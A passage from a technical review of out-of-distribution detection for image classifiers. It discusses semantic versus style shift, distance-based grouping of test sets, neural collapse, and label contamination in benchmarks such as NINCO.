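| DICE | −1.29 | −0.13 | +2.96 |
| GradNorm | −0.56 | −0.72 | +2.85 |
| RankFeat | +0.83 | −1.03 | +0.91 |

For five detectors, the effect of style changed from negative to positive. Long and colleagues explain that a moderate change of style hides a picture's content, while a drastic one, such as papercut, is conspicuous enough for the detector to flag the picture as novel. The Mahalanobis distance was more sensitive to style than to content, but style had only a tiny effect on MSP.

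Long and colleagues note that most detectors did better overall on the generated pictures. The detectors may have picked up patterns that the generator leaves in its images. That would raise AUROC at every level, including the closest, and might partly explain why most of the semantic slopes are smaller than on photographs.

### Why GradNorm and RankFeat have flat curves

Long and colleagues suspect that GradNorm and RankFeat rely on low-level features that CLIP's encoder doesn't extract. This can't fully explain GradNorm's results, because its semantic slope on the generated pictures was 2.85, higher than MSP's.

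Their analysis of the generated set suggests another cause. GradNorm tends to flag pictures for which the network spreads its probabilities evenly. Many ImageNet-21K photographs show several objects, which can spread the probabilities even if the objects are familiar. A generated picture usually shows only one. If crowded scenes are common at every semantic level, they could hide GradNorm's response to the content of the photographs. This also accounts for the drop in GradNorm's overall performance on the generated set, where the network is more confident because the objects appear alone. Counting the objects in each photograph would test this explanation.

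RankFeat stayed nearly flat on both sets. Its mean AUROC on this network was 0.573, barely above chance, which left little room for a trend.

GradNorm's performance also depends heavily on the classifier. In a second paper, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024, revised 2026), Long and colleagues ran it on OpenOOD's five test sets for ImageNet. It scored 0.728 on SSB-hard and 0.939 on iNaturalist with a ResNet-50, but fell below chance on all five sets with a vision transformer, scoring 0.359 to 0.452. A flat curve for GradNorm on a ResNet-50 therefore may not hold for other classifiers.

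### Does the split separate content from style?

To check the split, Long and colleagues classified pictures by comparing only one half of each picture's embedding with the same half of the class names' embeddings. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on ImageNet-C (the same classes with noise, blur and other corruptions) and on ImageNet-R (ImageNet classes in other styles, such as paintings).

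| Part of the embedding | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 70.1% | 44.4% | 64.8% |
| Semantic half | 67.5% | 43.1% | 66.8% |
| Covariate half | 7.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% |

The semantic half keeps nearly all the information about class and does slightly better than the full embedding on unusual styles, as expected if it contains less information about style. An alternative split based on principal component analysis scored only 39.2% on ordinary pictures.

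The covariate half still contains some information about content, though. Its accuracy is 7.3%, which is 73 times the 0.1% that random guessing would give with 1,000 classes, although Long and colleagues call it extremely low. A novel object can therefore slightly raise a picture's covariate distance even if the picture's style is ordinary.

The results on corrupted pictures are more worrying, because removing the "style" numbers gives almost no protection against blur and noise. Accuracy falls by 25.7 points with the full embedding and by 24.4 with the semantic half. A badly blurred teapot probably moves away from other teapots in the semantic half too, and the benchmark would count some of that as a change in content. None of these accuracies measures how much style remains in the semantic half. Training a classifier to predict a picture's style from that half alone would be a more direct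 test.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that training *W* on text is a limitation because CLIP's text and image embeddings don't line up perfectly. They suggest using a newer vision-language model. CLIP is also weak on fine-grained classes, so the lowest levels may mix true look-alikes with pictures only loosely related to a training class.

The definition of style is partly a choice. ImageNet-21K has classes such as "beach" and "snow", so the benchmark treats backgrounds as content and limits style to artistic styles, lighting and image processing. It also puts blur, sketches and low resolution on a single scale. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead treats each corruption or data source as a separate family, because different kinds of covariate shift can carry different risks and need different responses.

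### Averages over uneven groups

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes semantic and covariate shift as two orthogonal axes. They are separate by definition, but in ImageNet-21K they tend to occur together. Here are the numbers of pictures in nine of the 64 groups:

| | Semantic level 1 | Semantic level 4 | Semantic level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate level 1 | 472,201 | 103,532 | 898 |
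| Covariate level 4 | 8,397 | 291,404 | 217,905 |
| Covariate level 8 | 0 | 174 | 38,703 |

About 88% of the pictures at covariate level 8 are also at semantic level 8. Long and colleagues leave out groups with too few pictures, then average the remaining AUROCs in each row and column to get the two curves. The averages for two covariate levels can therefore cover different semantic levels.

If a group needed at least 100 pictures to count, covariate level 1 would average over all eight semantic levels, with a mean of 4.5, while covariate level 8 would average over only semantic levels 4 to 8, with a mean of 6. MSP gains 5.59 points per semantic level, so the difference in content alone should put it about 8 points higher at covariate level 8. Its fitted line instead falls by about 14 points. If the effects of content and style add up, an unusual style alone accounts for a drop of about 22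 points.

This calculation is rough, but the direction of the error is clear. For detectors like MSP, the missing groups make the effect of style look smaller than it is. They also slightly flatten the semantic curve, because the average at semantic level 8 includes groups with extreme styles that have no counterpart at level 1. So the averaging doesn't explain the large effect of content, but it does weaken the claim that style makes little difference.

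Average precision is even less suitable for these groups because it depends directly on their size. By that measure, all eight detectors appear to improve by 7 to 10 points per covariate level. Long and colleagues attribute this to the small groups at the high levels and advise against using those results. The generated set avoids both problems because its groups are the same size.

### The training labels also affect difficulty

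The distance between two images doesn't depend on how the training set divides images into classes, but Long and colleagues argue in their second paper that this division determines which novel classes a classifier can detect.

For a classifier with *k* training classes whose mean inputs are *μ*₁ to *μ*<sub>k</sub>, they define the semantic difference space as

*S* = span{*μ*₁ − *μ*₂, …, *μ*<sub>k−1</sub> − *μ*<sub>k</sub>}

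*S* contains every direction that can be built from the differences between the class means. If two training classes are centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), they differ only horizontally, so *S* is the horizontal axis. A novel class centred at (2, 10) is far from both, but it has the same horizontal position as the first class. A classifier that uses only horizontal position gives the novel class and the first class the same outputs.

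Long and colleagues prove that a linear classifier ends up in this state if the classes are equally common and form round clouds of equal width, and if training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight. A direction outside *S* doesn't help tell the classes apart, so nothing counteracts the shrinking, and its weights go to zero. Their extension to nonlinear networks requires further assumptions, such as independent inputs, that real pictures don't satisfy, so the proof gives a reason to expect the effect in deep networks but doesn't guarantee it.

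The test compared two ResNet-50 models. One was trained on 100 dog breeds as 100 separate classes, and the other on the same 100 breeds as a single class, "dog", along with 99 non-dog classes. Both were then tested on detecting 26 new dog breeds and, separately, 20 new non-dog classes.

| Detector | New breeds, one dog class | New breeds, 100 breed classes | Other objects, one dog class | Other objects, 100 breed classes |
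|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.514 | 0.740 | 0.811 | 0.952 |
| KNN | 0.503 | 0.754 | 0.747 | 0.980 |
| GradNorm | 0.501 | 0.589 | 0.615 | 0.943 |

With a single dog class, all 15 detectors in the study performed close to chance on new breeds. Repeating the experiment with other random choices of breeds gave the same result for the ten detectors that need no retraining.

This limits any ranking by image distance. Both networks trained on pictures of the same 100 breeds, so a picture of a new breed is equally far from its closest dog picture for both. Its CLIP-based grade would therefore be the same, although one network can't detect it and the other often can. ImageNet-1K has over a hundred dog classes but divides many other things more coarsely, and that difference alone may make pictures at the same semantic level differ in difficulty.

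Labels also affect how a classifier reacts to style. DomainNet shows the same kinds of object in six styles. Long and colleagues trained networks to name 300 of these kinds of object in five styles and tested them on the sixth. MSP detected the new style with an AUROC of 0.804 when it was quick line drawings and 0.530 when it was clip art. The networks correctly named only 14.5% of the objects in the line drawings, but 61.7% in the clip art. So MSP mostly flagged a new style when the network could no longer recognise the objects, a case where the warning is useful. KNN was less selective and reached 0.737 on the clip art.

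When they trained the networks to name the style instead, every detector was close to chance at finding new objects.

Long and colleagues also measured how well a network's features separate training pictures from novel ones. They trained a linear classifier on the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 to tell the two apart, using half of the novel pictures as labelled examples. On SSB-hard this probe had an AUROC of 0.968, compared with 0.772 for the best of ten ordinary detectors. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of pictures of the same 1,000 classes, the probe's AUROC was only 0.665. They conclude that the SSB-hard classes differ from the training classes in ways the network represents, and that existing detectors fail to use much of this information.

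The probe has a large advantage because it learns from labelled pictures of the classes it has to find, which no real detector can do for a class nobody anticipated. The probe does worse on NINCO (0.936) than on SSB-hard, whereas all ten detectors do better on NINCO.

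## Grouping test sets by distance and comparing detectors in each group

If the fitted lines from Long and colleagues are right, KNN beats GradNorm on distant images and loses to it on close ones, so the best detector may change with distance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) looked for such changes among 22 confidence scores. It used CLIP to grade whole test sets by distance instead of single images, sorted the sets into near, mid and far groups, and compared the scores within each group.

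### Four distances and three groups

The study uses four training sets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SuperCIFAR-100 (the CIFAR-100 images with labels merged into 20 broad classes) and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The main classifiers are 280 copies of VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and 40 copies of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-1K and then fine-tuned.

The VGG-13 networks differ in their training method. ConfidNet adds a separate module that learns to predict the probability of the true class to an ordinary classifier. DeVries, named after one of its inventors, lets the network take hints about the correct label during training in exchange for a penalty. Deep Gamblers gives the network the option to abstain.

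Each training set has eight test sets. Four distances, all computed from CLIP embeddings, describe how far each test set is from the training set:

- **Fréchet distance** compares the mean and spread of the two sets of embeddings. With a single feature, its square would be (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² + (*σ*₁ − *σ*₂)², so means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 5 give √(9 + 16) = 5.
- **Kernel Inception Distance** compares how similar pictures are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets.
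- **Class-mean distance** runs from each novel picture to the closest mean embedding of a training class, averaged over the pictures.
- **Class-name distance** does the same with the text embeddings of the class names.

The first two ignore the training classes. The other two can stay moderate for a very strange test set if its pictures lie fairly close to one class.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier put the four distances on a common scale and run k-means, an algorithm that divides items into *k* groups so that each item lies close to the average of its group. With *k* = 3, the results for two of the training sets include these:

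| Test set | CIFAR-10: Fréchet / class mean | Group | Tiny ImageNet: Fréchet / class mean | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 / 0.81 | near | 0.22 / 0.80 | near |
| iSUN (scenes) | 0.49 / 0.84 | mid | 0.38 / 0.71 | near |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.70 / 0.86 | mid | 0.79 / 0.87 | far |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.64 / 1.15 | far | 0.39 / 0.98 | mid |
| Textures | 0.67 / 1.06 | far | 0.47 / 0.93 | mid |

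SVHN is in the mid group for CIFAR-10 and the far group for Tiny ImageNet because the other sets' distances change, while its own hardly do. Places365 and Textures are much further than SVHN from every CIFAR-10 class mean, so they form the far group there. Both are closer to Tiny ImageNet, which leaves SVHN as the outlier.

Which group a test set falls in therefore depends on both the training set and the other test sets in the comparison. Adding a collection of medical scans, for example, could move another set from the far group to the mid group even if its pictures stayed the same.

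iSUN and Places365 both show scenes, yet they fall into different groups for all four training sets, so content alone doesn't determine the groups. The distances use whole CLIP embeddings, without the split into content and style that Long and colleagues tried to make, so differences in picture format may also move a set from one group to another.

### How the ranking tests work

The study measures detection mainly with AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. The system accepts pictures one at a time, from highest confidence to lowest, and after each one records the share of all pictures that are both novel and already accepted. AUGRC is the average of these shares, so lower is better.

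AUGRC is closely related to AUROC. If a fraction *p* of the pictures is novel, then

AUGRC = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − AUROC) + *p*²/2

With equal numbers of novel and familiar pictures and an AUROC of 0.9, AUGRC is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.15. For one classifier and one test set, *p* is the same for every confidence score, so AUROC and AUGRC rank the scores in the same order. Training-class pictures that the classifier mislabels don't count in this test.

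Averaging AUGRC over many test sets would let the sets with the largest differences dominate. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore rank the scores separately in each experiment and average the ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance. If they do, Conover's test compares the scores in pairs. The "top clique" is the best-ranked group in which no pair differs significantly.

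Their worked example compares six scores for identifying a classifier's mistakes on CIFAR-10 across 15 runs. GEN, a variant of entropy, has the best average rank at 1.67, followed by a learned confidence score at 2.20 and MSP at 3.07. The learned score does not differ significantly from GEN or MSP, but MSP is significantly worse than GEN, so the top clique contains only GEN and the learned score.

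Ranks don't show how much better one score is than another. A score that leads by 0.001 in every experiment gets the same rank as one that leads by 0.1. Ranks also can't show whether the far group is easier to detect than the near group, because every experiment has a first and last place, however difficult it is. The statistical tests may also find differences too easily, because they treat AUGRC and an older measure, AURC, as separate experiments, although both are computed from the same classifier outputs.

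### The leading scores change with distance

These are the main scores in the results that the report has not yet described:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Energy | The logarithm of the sum of *e*^logit over all classes, usually close to the largest logit |
| CTM | The highest cosine similarity between the image's features and the weights of a class |
| fDBD | The average distance to the boundaries with other classes, divided by the distance to the mean training feature |
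| NNGuide | Energy multiplied by the similarity to nearby training images, with confident ones counting more |
| Residual | The length of the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data |
| ViM | Residual combined with energy |
| KPCA error | How poorly a curved surface fitted to the training features reproduces the image's features |

In this table, the sign of energy is set so that a high value means high confidence. High values of Residual and KPCA error mean low confidence, so a detector reverses their sign.

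For VGG-13, maximum logit and energy perform best in the near group, often along with NNGuide. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier call maximum logit and energy margin-based because they depend on how far the top logit stands out. CTM, fDBD and energy perform best in the mid group, and CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in the far group. The researchers classify CTM and fDBD as geometry-aware because they depend on the direction of the features or their position relative to the class boundaries.

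For the fine-tuned transformers, by contrast, no type of score dominates the near group. KPCA error leads the mid group for three of the four training sets, while Residual, ViM and pNML lead the far group. pNML estimates how easily a small update to the last layer could change the prediction.

Pretraining makes the transformers' results on near test sets harder to interpret. Tiny ImageNet, when used as a near test set for CIFAR, takes its classes from ImageNet, so the transformer has already learned the "novel" classes during pretraining. This may make them easier to detect, as in the tests by Miyai and colleagues.

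Over all 48 combinations of classifier type, training set and distance group, using AUGRC, feature-based scores made up 49% of the top cliques in the near group, 64% in the mid group and 81% in the far group. With FPR95, the shares were 52%, 42% and 61%. The share was still highest in the far group, but it no longer rose steadily with distance.

The pairwise tests also don't correct for the large number of comparisons, so some of the differences they find are false. After correction, the average top clique grew from 2.8 scores to 5.0. On VGG-13, CTM then belonged to 10 of the 12 near cliques instead of 6. In the far group, fDBD belonged to 9 of 12, and energy and the maximum logit to only 3. The evidence that geometry helps on distant sets is therefore stronger than the evidence that the maximum logit beats CTM on close ones.

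OpenOOD's two-way split can hide the change. For transformers trained on CIFAR-100, eight scores tie for first in its far group. With three groups, KPCA error alone leads the mid group, and Residual and ViM tie for first in the far group. For CIFAR training sets, the only difference between the two far groups is that OpenOOD's includes SVHN, so moving SVHN out of the far group reduced the tie from eight scores to two.

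That sensitivity also weakens the case that distance is the cause. Each CIFAR training set has two near, four mid and two far test sets, but the only far test set for Tiny ImageNet is SVHN. A score that does best on SVHN may be good at detecting distant images in general or only at detecting house numbers.

### Neural collapse

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also ask why different classifiers favour different scores. Their answer involves neural collapse, a pattern that tends to appear when a network continues training after it has learned to label nearly every training picture correctly. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, give its four parts:

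1. The features of each class gather around the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, spread as widely as possible.
3. The last-layer weights of each class point in the same direction as its mean.
4. The classifier in effect chooses the class with the closest mean.

When the means of *C* classes are equally spaced and as far apart as possible, each pair has a cosine similarity of −1/(*C* − 1). Three means are 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5. For 100 classes the cosine is about −0.01, so the means are almost at right angles.

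This arrangement needs at least *C* − 1 feature dimensions. Kim and Yoon point out that ViT-B, a common vision transformer, has only 768, so it can't fully collapse on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measure the first three parts with eight numbers, all of which fall as collapse becomes stronger. One compares the spread within classes to the spread between them. Six describe how unequal the lengths and angles are and how far the angles are from the ideal, with separate values for the class means and the weights. The last measures the mismatch between weights *W* and centred class means *M*, after each has been scaled to unit size:

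mismatch = ‖*W*ᵀ/‖*W*‖ − *M*/‖*M*‖‖²

The mismatch equals 2 minus twice the overall cosine similarity, so 0 means perfect alignment and 2 means no alignment. The VGG-13 averages for the four training sets range from 0.03 to 0.13 (similarities of 0.98 to 0.94), while those for the transformers range from 0.85 to 1.27 (similarities of 0.57 to 0.37).

### Why collapse could help with distant inputs and not close ones

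Suppose a network has collapsed and every class has a weight vector of length 1 and no bias. The logit for a class is then the length of the image's feature vector multiplied by its cosine similarity to the class weights. This table uses invented numbers:

| Image | Feature length | Highest cosine (CTM) | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training class | 10 | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| Distant novel class | 26 | 0.40 | 10.4 |
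| Close novel class | 8 | 0.97 | 7.8 |
| Near-perfect look-alike | 10 | 0.98 | 9.8 |

Features from a training-class picture point almost exactly towards the mean of its class, so CTM gives the picture a score close to 1. A distant picture doesn't match any of the patterns the network has learned, so its features usually point between the class means or away from all of them. With 100 widely spaced means, even features exactly halfway between two means have a cosine of only about 0.7 with each. CTM therefore easily separates distant pictures from training-class ones.

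The maximum logit can fail on the same picture because a long feature vector makes up for a poor match in direction. In the table, the distant image gets a higher logit than the training-class image. CTM divides by the vector's length, which removes this problem.

Close novel classes are harder for CTM because the network has to suppress features that vary within a class to bring all pictures of that class together. Long and colleagues trained a network with a single dog class, and it seems to have suppressed the differences between breeds, so new breeds landed inside the dog cluster.

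Feature length can still help in such cases. If a new breed produces a slightly shorter feature vector in the same direction, the maximum logit falls but CTM hardly changes. The near-perfect look-alike doesn't differ in length either, so neither score can detect it.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. They take the change in which scores lead as confirmation that unusual feature lengths make the maximum logit fail on distant sets, but other differences between the test sets could produce the same change. They also note that features of familiar pictures are usually longer than those of novel ones, which would help the maximum logit. Comparing feature lengths in the near, mid and far groups would test their explanation more directly.

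Kim and Yoon found part of the predicted geometry in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. A typical training-class picture had a small Mahalanobis distance to one class mean and large distances to the others. Novel pictures tended to have large distances to every mean, with none clearly the smallest. These are averages over each test set, so some close novel pictures could still lie inside a training cluster.

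Tighter clusters can worsen detection. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with and without CenterLoss, a penalty on the distance between an image's features and its class mean. The penalty improved classification accuracy but lowered average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937 over three test sets: SVHN, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and random noise. Ray argues that tight clusters narrow the margins between classes and distort the covariance matrix used to compute the Mahalanobis distance.

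That result comes from only one training set. The detector's last stage had trained on 5,000 SVHN pictures, so its AUROC on other SVHN pictures is too high. An average over such different test sets also can't show whether the loss came mainly from close classes, as the collapse explanation would predict. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, whose experiments Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite, controlled how strong the collapse was during training and found that stronger collapse helped detection.

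### The measured link between collapse and detector rankings

If collapse affects which scores work, the scores should rank similarly on classifiers with similar collapse measurements. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier check this with a Mantel test. For every pair of classifiers, they calculate how different the eight measurements are and how different the rankings of the scores are. The Mantel *r* is the correlation between these two lists of differences. They shuffle the rankings among the classifiers 9,999 times to see what correlations chance alone would give.

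The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70, and chance rarely produced values that high (*p* ≤ 0.002). Two controls reduced it:

| Classifiers | No control | Control for performance on training classes | Control for training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, ConfidNet | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| VGG-13, DeVries | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| VGG-13, Deep Gamblers | 0.37 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Fine-tuned transformer | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

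So the link doesn't arise only because better classifiers have both stronger collapse and different rankings. But much of it comes from differences between training sets. Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 resemble each other in many ways, including collapse. For the transformers, controlling for performance, training set and learning rate together left a nonsignificant correlation of only 0.09.

A second test compared VGG-13 networks trained on the same data with different methods. Networks that differed more in collapse also tended to differ more in their top cliques. The correlation was weaker for the near group (0.34 and 0.36) than for the mid and far groups (0.41 to 0.62), which fits the idea that collapse matters most for distant inputs. Collapse and the top cliques did not change together when dropout was switched on or off.

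The individual training sets also fit the explanation fairly well. On VGG-13, Tiny ImageNet has the tightest clusters relative to the distance between them, and its weights align closely with the class means. CTM works best there. CIFAR-100 has the largest mismatch between weights and means, and fDBD, which uses the class boundaries directly, does well there.

### Predicting which scores will work

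This could make it possible to choose a confidence score without any novel pictures. For each score, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a logistic regression on the VGG-13 results to estimate the probability that the score belongs to the top clique, using only the eight collapse measurements as inputs. They then applied these models to 56 ResNet-18 networks and shortlisted every score with a probability of at least 0.5.

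They judge a shortlist by its regret, the difference in AUGRC between the best score on the list and the best of all 22. These are the averages in thousandths:

| Choice | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlist from collapse measurements | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Always CTM | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |

The shortlist reduced regret by 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM, the best fixed choice. That comparison favors the shortlist, because its regret is based on whichever of its roughly eight scores turns out best, while CTM is a single score. Compared with the random shortlist, a fairer baseline, the reduction was about 36% for the near and mid groups and 65% for the far group. Someone deploying a classifier would still have to pick one score from the shortlist.

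The differences are also small in absolute terms. If half of the pictures are novel, a regret of 2.08 thousandths corresponds to a loss of about 0.008 in AUROC, and the shortlist reduces that loss to about 0.004.

Although the best detector differed between distance groups, knowing the group did not always help. In a version with 20 scores, adding the correct group as an input cut regret from 0.80 to 0.40 in the far group but raised it in the near and mid groups.

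The predictions also didn't transfer well to other kinds of classifier. For fine-tuned transformers and 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same size had about the same regret as the predicted one. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 ResNet-50 models and found that no detector was best for every training recipe.

### CLIP as a ruler for whole test sets

Three versions of CLIP ordered the test sets similarly on three of the four distances, with rank correlations of at least 0.83. The fourth, class-name distance, was unstable, and two versions of CLIP gave partly opposite orders for CIFAR-100 (a rank correlation of −0.33). Leaving out class-name distance didn't change the groups.

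This agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable, but different versions of CLIP can share the same weaknesses. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier point out that CLIP has trouble distinguishing aircraft variants, flower species and car models. Its embeddings of industrial parts reflect the type of part more than surface scratches. CLIP may therefore give similar distances to novel classes that differ in important ways, including the look-alikes that a benchmark most needs to grade.

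A classifier can also rely on cues that barely affect CLIP's distances. If it recognises a class mainly by texture or background, it may be confident about a set that shares them, even if CLIP places that set far away. A near set can be easy to detect if a small change in colour moves its pictures away from every training cluster.

Nobody has checked whether the three groups match how hard detection is for a classifier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest grouping the test sets by detector performance on classifiers outside the study, then comparing those groups with the CLIP groups. Until someone does this, "near" and "far" describe positions in CLIP's embedding space, and changes in which detectors perform best can't show how fast detection gets easier with distance.

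The scale can't become much finer with so few test sets. With four or more groups, at least one always contained a single set. Even with three, SVHN is alone in the far group for Tiny ImageNet. The silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, was 0.46 for three groups and 0.45 for two, so three groups are barely better separated than two. On ImageNet, the same method gave two groups, which is no finer than the usual near-versus-far split.

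Every picture in a test set also gets the same grade. CIFAR-100 counts as near for CIFAR-10, but it contains both pickup trucks, which closely resemble a CIFAR-10 class, and clocks, which don't.

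## Hard classes and wrong labels

A novel class can rank as hard because it looks like a training class, or because many of its pictures actually show one. For example, the ImageNet-21K class "police dog" mostly contains German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class. A classifier that confidently labels one of these pictures "German shepherd" is right, but a benchmark that uses "police dog" as a novel class counts the answer as a failure.

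### How familiar objects lower a score

Suppose 20% of a novel class's images show training classes, and the detector can't tell them from ordinary training-class images, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. If it scores 0.90 on the other 80%, the measured AUROC is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.82

Even a perfect detector would reach only 0.90 on this class.

These images can also change the class's grade. If the clean images get an average confidence of 0.40 and the familiar ones get 0.90, the severity score rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Such images also collect at the nearest level of a CLIP ranking. A WordNet ranking uses only the class's position in the tree, so these images don't make a class rank as harder.

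Long and colleagues describe three kinds of label problems: similar labels, such as those of their two elephant classes; overlapping labels, such as "food" for corn; and insufficient labels, which leave out a familiar object.

### Familiar objects in twelve test sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, measured how common the problem is. They inspected 400 random images from each of twelve test sets for ImageNet-1K and counted an image as contaminated if it showed an object from any training class, even in the background. They left out unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample. Here are ten of the sets:

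| Test set | Source | Contaminated images |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scene photographs | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, Hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| Galil and colleagues' benchmark | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD, 1,000 random classes | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% |
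| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Open Images | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

The class filters that Galil and colleagues applied to ImageNet-21K evidently missed a lot. For example, they left in "orange tree", even though its pictures show oranges, which are a training class.

Many contaminated images are correctly labeled. A picture of a table knife beside a plate belongs in the class "table knife", but it also shows a plate, and "plate" is a training class. Whether a detector should accept that picture depends on what the system is for. These percentages include such images, so they are higher than the rate of label errors.

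The Easy split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark is more contaminated than the Hard split by 11.8 percentage points. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Labeling problems are therefore not always concentrated in the hard classes, at least when the grades come from WordNet.

Assuming an AUROC of 0.5 on contaminated images can also be too pessimistic. At these rates, that assumption means no detector could score above 0.733 on the Easy split, but the maximum logit scored 0.787. The ResNet-50 must have given many contaminated images lower scores than ordinary training-class images, perhaps because the familiar objects were small or partly hidden.

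If the AUROC on contaminated images is 0.65 in both splits, the AUROC on clean images would be about 0.94 in the Easy split and 0.78 in the Hard split, a gap of 0.16 instead of the measured 0.06. Contamination may therefore have hidden much of the effect of distance. But if the Hard split's familiar objects are easier to recognise, so that the AUROC on contaminated images is 0.55 there and 0.70 in the Easy split, the gap between the clean images is only about 0.03.

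### Building a test set by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires a person to look at the images, because an automatic filter would already have to solve the detection problem. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by checking every image themselves. It has 64 classes, 35 of which come from Species.

They first checked each candidate class against WordNet's definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia. They rejected a candidate if any name listed for a training class could cover it. For example, the training class "orangutan" also has the Latin name of the Bornean species, but they excluded Sumatran orangutans because "orangutan" covers both species.

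They then removed every image that showed, or might have shown, an object from a training class. Because 1,000 classes are hard to remember, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely labels beside each image. They also removed images in which the novel object was missing, such as those of animal tracks.

### Better classifiers can get worse scores

Contamination can penalise a classifier for recognising more of what is in an image. In one picture of a flying fox, a vision transformer recognised oranges in the background with enough confidence for the detector to accept the image. A ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejected the image. The benchmark therefore counted an error for the transformer but not for the ResNet-50.

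This can reverse a ranking. Suppose 40% of the test images are contaminated. Detector A recognises the familiar objects in them, so it scores 0.50 on those images and 0.90 on the clean ones. Detector B often misses the familiar objects, and scores 0.75 on the contaminated images and 0.80 on the clean ones. B's overall score is higher, at 0.78 against 0.74, although A is better on the images that really are novel.

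The effect on FPR95 can be even larger. A perfect detector set to accept 95% of training-class images should also accept about 95% of the Species images that contain training-class objects, which would give it a false positive rate of 54%. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed these images from their Species sample, a vision transformer's rate fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed false positives on Species contained training-class objects.

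The ranking of detection scores also changed between the older test sets and NINCO. For one vision transformer, ViM was the best score on the older sets, but the Mahalanobis distance was best on NINCO. Relative Mahalanobis, which subtracts an image's distance to the training set as a whole, moved from sixth place to second.

NINCO also contains different classes, however, so cleaning may not be the only cause. The same paper also tested the clean images left over from its samples of the older sets. On these images, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM tied for first, and relative Mahalanobis was a close third. Cleaning therefore seems to account for much of the change, but not all.

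With MSP, transformers pretrained with CLIP led on the older sets, but ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, overtook them on NINCO. This change is more likely to come from NINCO's particular classes than from cleaning, because a CLIP-pretrained transformer was still first on the cleaned older sets, with an average false positive rate of 37.3% against 38.6% for ConvNeXt-B.

### Classes that stay hard on clean images

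NINCO is still hard after hand-checking. The table shows the share of novel images accepted by two networks, both pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Each network used the Mahalanobis distance with a threshold that accepts 95% of training-class images.

| Novel class | Commonly confused with | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% | 100% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% | 87% |
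| Donuts | Bagel | 84% | 77% |
| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% | 83% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% | 75% |
| Long-tailed silverfish | | 8% | 92% |
| California pitcher plant | | 0% | 2% |

The two detectors accepted fur seals about as often as real training-class images. Label errors can't explain this, because almost every fur seal picture would have to show a sea lion, and the authors had checked them all.

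The pictures also contain enough information to identify the animal. A vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet-21K, which includes fur seals, labelled 92% of the pictures "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion". So the problem is what a classifier learns from the 1,000 training classes, or how the confidence score uses it.

A method that improves the average doesn't necessarily improve detection of hard classes. For the vision transformer, replacing MSP with the maximum logit lowered the mean false positive rate over all 64 classes from 51.9% to 37.8%. Most of the gain came from easier classes. The rate for redbreast sunfish fell from 76% to 12%, while the rate for cat-faced spiders rose from 90% to 96%.

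ImageNet-21K pretraining seems to help for reasons beyond including the novel classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial difference in how much pretraining helped between NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and those that don't, although NINCO's 64 classes are too few to rule out a smaller effect of overlap.

NINCO's classes were chosen to be varied and difficult, so the dataset can't show how often classes like the fur seal occur. ImageNet-OOD is a larger option. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a manually curated set of 31,807 images from 637 classes. Grading those classes by distance would give a difficulty curve with much less contamination.

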